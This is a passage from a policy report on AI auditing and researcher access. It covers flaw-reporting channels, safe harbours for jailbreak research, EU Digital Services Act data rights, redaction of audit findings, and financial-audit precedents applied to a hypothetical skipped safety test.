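FLARE-AI is useful mainly because one flaw often affects many products. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on its rivals' models, but there is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. FLARE-AI does not publish reports or impose a waiting period, so the publication date depends on the researcher and on the recipients' rules. It also gives the researcher no legal protection. Its designers have tested prototypes with security researchers who filed reports on real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether companies receive more reports or fix problems faster.

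### What the major developers offer

OpenAI responded to a draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the wording left its scope somewhat unclear. Other developers' safe harbours were mostly limited to traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process for suspended users only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

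Since then the developers have built more ways to report problems. The FLARE-AI survey compared 12 reporting systems, four of them run by or for major AI developers:

| | Anthropic, via HackerOne | Google AI vulnerability programme | OpenAI, via Bugcrowd | OpenAI "Report Content" form | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities | Safety incidents | Any flaw |
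| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Compulsory fields | 5 | 8 or 9 | 4 | 6 to 9 | 6 |
| Provides for public disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Left to the researcher |

These channels cover less than the 2025 proposal. Google, for example, recognises four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and it sends reports about harmful content elsewhere. A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives women worse career advice might not know which form to use. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted had not heard of the OpenAI and Anthropic channels.

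A company that offers a reporting form may still close the researcher's account or sue. The closest thing to a common promise not to do so is in the EU's Code of Practice, and its period of 30 business days is much shorter than the usual 90 days. But the promise protects only evaluators the companies have selected, so researchers who test on their own initiative cannot rely on it.

### Could attackers hide behind a safe harbour?

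The legal safe harbour would protect only people who could show afterwards, in court if necessary, that they had followed the rules. Companies can object that criminals would call themselves researchers, but this objection is weak for the legal safe harbour because a fraudster who used a jailbreak to write scam emails could not show that. Criminal law would also still apply to both researchers and fraudsters. Attackers already ignore the terms of service, so the present restrictions burden honest researchers more than attackers.

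Account suspension is more difficult, because the company has to act before anyone can know what the user intends. A request for help with a nerve agent looks the same whether it comes from a chemist testing the safeguards or a terrorist, and if the model answers, the company cannot take the answer back after investigating. The risk has grown since 2024 as models have become more capable.

A company could address this by suspending suspicious accounts immediately and reinstating genuine researchers quickly after an independent review. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, it could reasonably require approval in advance. But pre-approval favours people at well-known institutions and lets a company choose partners unlikely to criticise it. Requiring it would be hard to justify for a study of political bias or copied artwork, where a dishonest user gains little from the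 exemption.

Brundage and colleagues likewise want safe harbours to protect only researchers who follow established good practice, and to avoid a "liability gap". Researchers who carelessly damaged a system would presumably still be responsible for the damage.

### A right to data in the European Union

The EU has gone further than voluntary promises. Article 40 of the DSA, the law behind the platform audits, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content, discrimination, or harm to elections or children. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of access:

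| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Independent researchers, including those at nonprofits | "Vetted" researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| What they can get | What the service already shows publicly, in real time if technically possible | Internal data, if the project needs it |
| Who receives the request | The platform | A national regulator |
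| Time allowed | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator, with possible extensions |
| Publication | No duty to publish | The researcher must commit to publishing the results free of charge |

Both groups must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need. A journalist without a research post could use the first route but usually not the second.

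Internal data can be very revealing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure for vetted access, gives examples such as the data behind personalised recommendations, content moderation records, and results of experiments on new features. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but researchers can also request unlisted data.

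Vetted researchers have been able to apply for platform data since 29 October 2025. They apply through an online portal to the regulator (the Digital Services Coordinator) in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The regulator in the platform's country always makes the final decision, and for many large American companies this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If the regulator approves the project, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" specifying the data and how the researcher will access it, for example by download or only inside a secure computing environment.

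The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if the platform does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Commercial considerations can justify stricter security, but they are not automatically a reason to refuse access. The platform can also propose mediation, which is voluntary and leaves the final decision with the regulator.

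These terms are better in two ways than those in most of the contracts described earlier. Researchers must publish their results as a condition of access, and the platform has no right to approve those results. The platform also cannot restrict researchers' analytical tools or make them delete data unless the regulator's conditions expressly allow it. A vetted researcher can therefore keep evidence that a contracted auditor might have to leave behind.

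Researchers who want public data have a weaker remedy. If a platform refuses, they can complain to a national regulator or the Commission. But the Commission does not decide individual cases and acts only if it suspects a systematic violation. A researcher studying an election may get the data long after the vote.

### Enforcement against X and other platforms

By October 2025 the Commission had opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, partly over researchers' access to public data. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025. In October the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access.

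The Commission fined X on 5 December 2025, in its first decision finding that a company had violated the DSA. On researchers' access, it found that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping, and that X's procedure for requesting data put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in California over the same kind of term. An American company can thus be fined in Europe for a contract term that it can try to enforce in a US court.

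X is challenging the fine in the EU's courts. In September 2026 the United States asked to join the case on X's side, and the EU replied that it was ready to defend its decision, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). On 15 July 2026 the EU had announced that it accepted measures X proposed to remedy its violations, as Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports. Researchers may therefore get better access before the court rules on the fine. The process has still been slow, since the Commission accepted the remedies two years after publishing its preliminary findings against X in July 2024.

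### Whether Article 40 covers AI chatbots

Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has formally designated, so a chatbot is not covered just because it is popular or powerful. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, and from then on researchers will be able to request data about ChatGPT. Article 40 does not cover other stand-alone chatbots, such as Anthropic's Claude, unless the Commission designates them too.

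It is less certain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. People often use it without searching the web, and the DSA has no separate category for AI services. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the decision does not appear to separate the search function from the rest. It suggests that ordinary chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission agrees, a vetted researcher could perhaps obtain data on how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis. Otherwise, researchers might get little more than data on how ChatGPT finds, ranks and cites websites.

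Researchers can more easily get access to AI features inside a designated service. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin, is already using vetted access to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites. Researchers may be able to get access to Grok for the same reason, since it is built into X. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* distinguished Grok from ChatGPT because Grok is part of a social network.

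The right to public data will probably help less with chatbots than with social media. Anyone can read a public post on X, but ChatGPT normally shows each answer only to the user who asked. Researchers who want to know how it answers dangerous questions must still ask those questions themselves. Article 40 entitles them to data but does not expressly permit jailbreaks, so OpenAI could suspend their accounts for attempting them.

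## When findings may be withheld and when auditors must report them

Independent researchers mostly decide for themselves when to publish, but auditors who have read a company's confidential files usually have to negotiate with the company first. The company often has a good reason to keep some of that material secret, but it can use a reason for removing one paragraph to justify removing the finding as well. US law has dealt with a similar problem in financial auditing, where auditors normally keep their clients' secrets but sometimes have to report them to the government.

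### Six reasons for secrecy

| Reason | What it justifies withholding | From whom | For how long | Does it cover the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods, formulas, product plans | Competitors, and therefore the public, but not regulators who must keep them confidential | While they give the company an advantage | Rarely |
| Unfixed security flaw | How to exploit it | Everyone except people who can fix it or protect users | Until the fix or a fixed deadline, often 90 days | Sometimes, for the same period |
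| Dangerous technical detail | Instructions that would help someone build a weapon | Everyone who does not need them, including most officials | Indefinitely, with regular reviews | Only briefly, while the company blocks access |
| Personal data | Names, job applications, conversations | The public, and auditors who do not need them | As long as someone could identify the person | Only if the group is tiny |
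| Possible factual error | The disputed passage | Everyone except the company | Days or a few weeks | Yes, until the auditor has checked it |
| Candour | Interview notes and the names of staff | The public and the employee's managers | As long as managers could retaliate | No |

Auditors have a strong reason to leave a training method out of a report, because a company cannot recover a trade secret once it is revealed. But revealing that a company skipped a test would not help a rival build a better model. Occasionally the conclusion itself, such as an estimate of how much AI speeds up a company's research, has commercial value. The auditor can then publish a range, or state only whether the company has crossed a safety threshold.

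The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. The company that owns the secret cannot sue them under trade secret law, though it might still try to sue for breach of contract.

Attackers can learn where to look from even the bare conclusion about a security flaw, so publishing it may have to wait for the fix. But some companies never fix the flaw. After the deadline, customers need at least a warning so that they can stop using the affected feature.

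In 2011, after two research teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, a US government advisory board recommended that journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, the board supported publishing both papers, though its members split over one of them. They agreed that the public should know the result but disagreed about publishing the methods. An AI auditor could likewise report that a model gave accurate help with a pathogen without printing the model's answer.

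An auditor can also withhold an entire conclusion because of a possible factual error, but only until they have checked it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct facts without influencing the conclusions. A company that still disagrees can publish a rebuttal.

Bank supervision is the best precedent for hiding conclusions to protect candour. US examiners keep their ratings of individual banks secret, partly to encourage bankers to speak openly and partly because a bad rating could start a run on a bank that would otherwise survive. But this secrecy also keeps depositors from seeing supervisors' warnings. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. An AI company has a weaker case for such secrecy because news of a skipped test would not cause the equivalent of a bank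 run.

### How to keep less secret

Auditors can settle much of the conflict between confidentiality and disclosure by separating a finding from its details. Suppose an auditor's full report says that Maria Lopez, an engineer, admitted that her company released a model on 12 January without running its cyberattack test. The reason was that 60 of the 400 test tasks, which imitate a particular control system for power stations, did not work. The public version could say that the company released the model on 12 January without running the test, because part of it did not work. This protects the engineer and the design of the test, and readers still learn what the company did.

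A regulator could receive the full report while the public receives this shorter version. This works best if the auditor sends the regulator's copy directly, so the company cannot shorten it first. Brundage and colleagues also want reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. If both versions follow it, officials can quickly see which parts the public version lacks. The regulator still needs the expertise to understand the full report and the security to store it.

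Written reasons make it harder to remove a passage merely because it is embarrassing. In US freedom of information cases, an agency that withholds documents normally has to list them and justify each decision, and a judge can read the documents in private. The agency must also release any part that it can reasonably separate from the secret material. An AI company could keep a similar list of the passages it removes from an audit report.

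California's SB 813 (text reproduced by CalMatters) and the Illinois audit law have a weaker version of this rule, requiring a published reason only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". That makes sense when an explanation would reveal the secret, but a company could also use the exception to avoid explaining anything. The exception would do less harm if an outside reviewer always received the full reason.

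Each redaction could also have an expiry date. A company might redact a flaw for 90 days and a product plan until launch, and would have to justify any extension. Without an expiry date, outsiders have to keep asking for material they may not be able to identify.

Someone other than the company has to settle disputes over whether a finding may be withheld or must be reported. A regulator has the authority but may not know which technical passages are dangerous. Another AI evaluator would probably know, but may want work from the same company. A small panel with a security expert and a lawyer could combine the necessary skills, though it would take some time and money.

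Companies can object that a reviewer may not see how rivals could combine details that are harmless on their own. The company can explain the danger to the reviewer, and a disputed detail can stay secret until the reviewer decides. The auditor's conclusion should not have to wait until every dispute is settled, or a company could delay the whole report by starting disputes over hundreds of small redactions.

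### Working papers in financial auditing

Companies that sell shares to the US public must have outside auditors check their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets the auditors' standards and inspects their work. Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded large numbers of Enron documents.

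The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, its standard on working papers, would have made that shredding a clear breach of the rules. Auditors must:

- keep their papers for seven years, even if they never finish the audit;
- record enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what they did and found;
- keep evidence that contradicts their final conclusion;
- complete the file within 14 days of releasing the report;
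- delete nothing after that, and mark any addition with its date, author and reason.

The seven-year period comes from Sarbanes-Oxley, according to the PCAOB. The 14-day limit replaced an earlier limit of 45 days, according to the SEC. A longer limit gives auditors more time to alter the evidence after someone questions the report.

The rule on unfinished audits would be particularly useful for AI. A company that ended an evaluator's contract after bad early results could no longer demand that the evaluator destroy the evidence. AI auditors' papers might include dangerous model outputs, so they would need more secure storage. A sealed archive outside the company's control could both preserve the evidence and keep those outputs secure.

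### Who checks the financial auditors

The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers. The PCAOB publishes the faults they find without naming the audited companies. It keeps criticisms of the firm's quality controls secret for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. This gives the firm a reason to fix the problems, but investors may never learn that they existed.

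The inspectors judged that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors often pick the riskiest audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that audit quality improved again in the 2025 inspections. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the six largest firms also had better results. These figures suggest that inspections can reveal poor work even in a mature profession, but they do not prove that inspections caused the improvement.

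Firms can also cheat if they learn what will be inspected. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that it had altered past audit work after obtaining stolen information about which audits the PCAOB would inspect. AI evaluators have the same reason to keep their test plans secret from the companies they examine.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its strength would depend on politics, as the PCAOB's does. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that part. In June 2026 the board's chair announced plans to overhaul its inspections (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to employ an outside expert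 to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). By August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

### Missing evidence and departing auditors

A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence will usually either issue a qualified opinion, accepting the accounts except for a specified matter, or issue a disclaimer, giving no opinion. If the company itself imposed a serious restriction, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim.

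The SEC normally rejects accounts with either kind of opinion if the auditor lacked evidence, and a rejection can endanger the company's stock exchange listing. Companies therefore have a strong reason to hand over their records. An AI company that withholds evidence rarely faces such a serious consequence. For example, Facebook's auditor reached no conclusion on whether the company had met several of its duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, and Facebook could continue to operate.

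A company could also try to escape a bad opinion by changing auditors. US listed companies must announce a change within four business days and disclose any disagreements with the old auditor from the previous two years. They must also publish a letter from the old auditor stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Some audit firms must also notify the SEC, and AS 1310, a PCAOB standard described in the Federal Register, extends this duty to all registered firms.

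The Illinois AI audit law has no comparable rule. A developer could dismiss an auditor who raised an awkward question and hire another, and the published report might not mention the first auditor.

### When financial auditors must report crimes

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which is the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1*, contains the strongest reporting duty. It applies when an auditor discovers that a company may have broken any law:

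1. The auditor assesses whether the violation is likely and how it could affect the accounts.
2. The auditor informs the company's managers and ensures that the audit committee, a group of independent directors, knows about it, unless it is clearly inconsequential.
3. If the violation has a material effect on the accounts, and the company's failure to fix it is serious enough to change the audit opinion or make the auditor resign, the auditor reports directly to the board.
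4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send the report to the SEC. Resigning does not end this duty.

Private parties cannot sue an auditor over the findings in such a report, but the SEC can fine an auditor who deliberately fails to send one. Both rules make it easier for auditors to resist a client who wants findings withheld.

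Auditors have seldom reached the last steps. Congress added Section 10A in 1995, but the SEC brought its first cases under it only in late 2000, according to FindLaw. The Government Accountability Office counted about 30 reports to the SEC between 1996 and 2003, a period that included the Enron scandal. Companies may usually have fixed problems before step 3, or auditors may have been reluctant to report the clients who paid them.

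### Where the comparison breaks down

Financial auditors measure violations in money, and Section 10A mainly protects investors. A skipped safety test may cost a company almost nothing and still endanger the public. Financial auditors also share detailed accounting rules, whereas AI auditors often disagree about which test to run. Financial accounts cover a fixed period, but a company can change an AI model during the audit.

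Financial auditing has not solved the problem of payment either, since the company still pays the firm that audits it. Section 10A reduces this conflict of interest by requiring independent directors, rather than managers, to hire and supervise the auditor. It also requires the partner in charge to step down after five years and bars the firm from selling the company services such as bookkeeping during the audit. AI companies could adopt these rules before anyone agrees on how to measure safety.

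### Who would learn of a skipped safety test

Suppose the developer in the earlier example had promised, in its published safety framework, to run the cyberattack test before every release. It skips the test in January 2029, when the Illinois audit duty and California's AB 1405 both apply, and an auditor finds out in March. These people would learn of it:

| Rules | Managers | Board | Authorities | Public |
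|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential contract | When the auditor tells them | If managers pass it on | Only through a legal demand or a whistleblower | Not unless the contract allows it |
| Illinois act | When they receive the report | If managers pass it on | Within 30 days of the report, with redactions | At the same stage, with redactions |
| California's AB 1405 | When they receive the report | If managers pass it on | Not automatically | Not unless the contract allows it |
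| Section 10A, as written | Promptly, if the financial auditor finds out | Promptly, through the audit committee | Only if the effect on the accounts is material and the company fails to act | Not under Section 10A |

An auditor bound by a confidential contract can do little if managers ignore the finding. California's whistleblower rules for frontier developers protect the company's own staff, not outside auditors. If the company had told investors that it always ran the test, the auditor could report the matter to the SEC, whose rules forbid using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations. If the company never mentioned the test to investors, the auditor probably can't use that route.

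Under the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the public would eventually learn of the finding, provided the auditor considered the skipped test a material deviation. But an auditor who discovered the problem in March might not finish the report until December, and the company could publish in January 2030, a year after releasing the model. Meanwhile, the act lets the company impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor. Anyone will be able to report a critical safety incident to the state, but skipping a test is not such an incident.

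AB 1405, as reproduced by CalMatters, requires the auditor to describe whether the company followed the internal safety protocols within the audit's scope. The skipped test would therefore have to appear in the report, which goes to the company. If the audit firm left it out to please the client, the firm would break the law, and one of its employees could safely tell the Attorney General. The state might therefore be more likely to hear about the test if the firm omitted it than if the firm reported it.

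Section 10A would help less than its strict deadlines suggest. It would apply only if the developer had listed its shares or filed to sell them to the public, and the firm auditing the accounts would have no particular reason to check whether safety tests had been run. If the firm did learn of a skipped test, it would have to make sure the audit committee knew, because California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and the omission would count as an illegal act. But California's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to matter in the accounts of a company with over $500 million in revenue, so the SEC would probably hear nothing unless the model had caused expensive damage.

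Legislators could adapt Section 10A by replacing its financial threshold with one based on danger. The auditor would tell managers and the board in March that the model was on sale without its cyberattack test. If they did not promptly run the test or withdraw the model, the board would have one business day to inform the regulator. If the board failed to do so, the auditor would have to inform the regulator instead. The auditor would also need Section 10A's protection from lawsuits.

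Such a duty might make engineers less open with auditors, but the company could usually avoid a report by fixing the problem. The duty would also need a clear threshold, or auditors might report every late document to protect themselves. A company that sold an untested model, then quickly ran the test and passed, would not have to tell the regulator, so the annual public report would still need to record that the model was sold untested.
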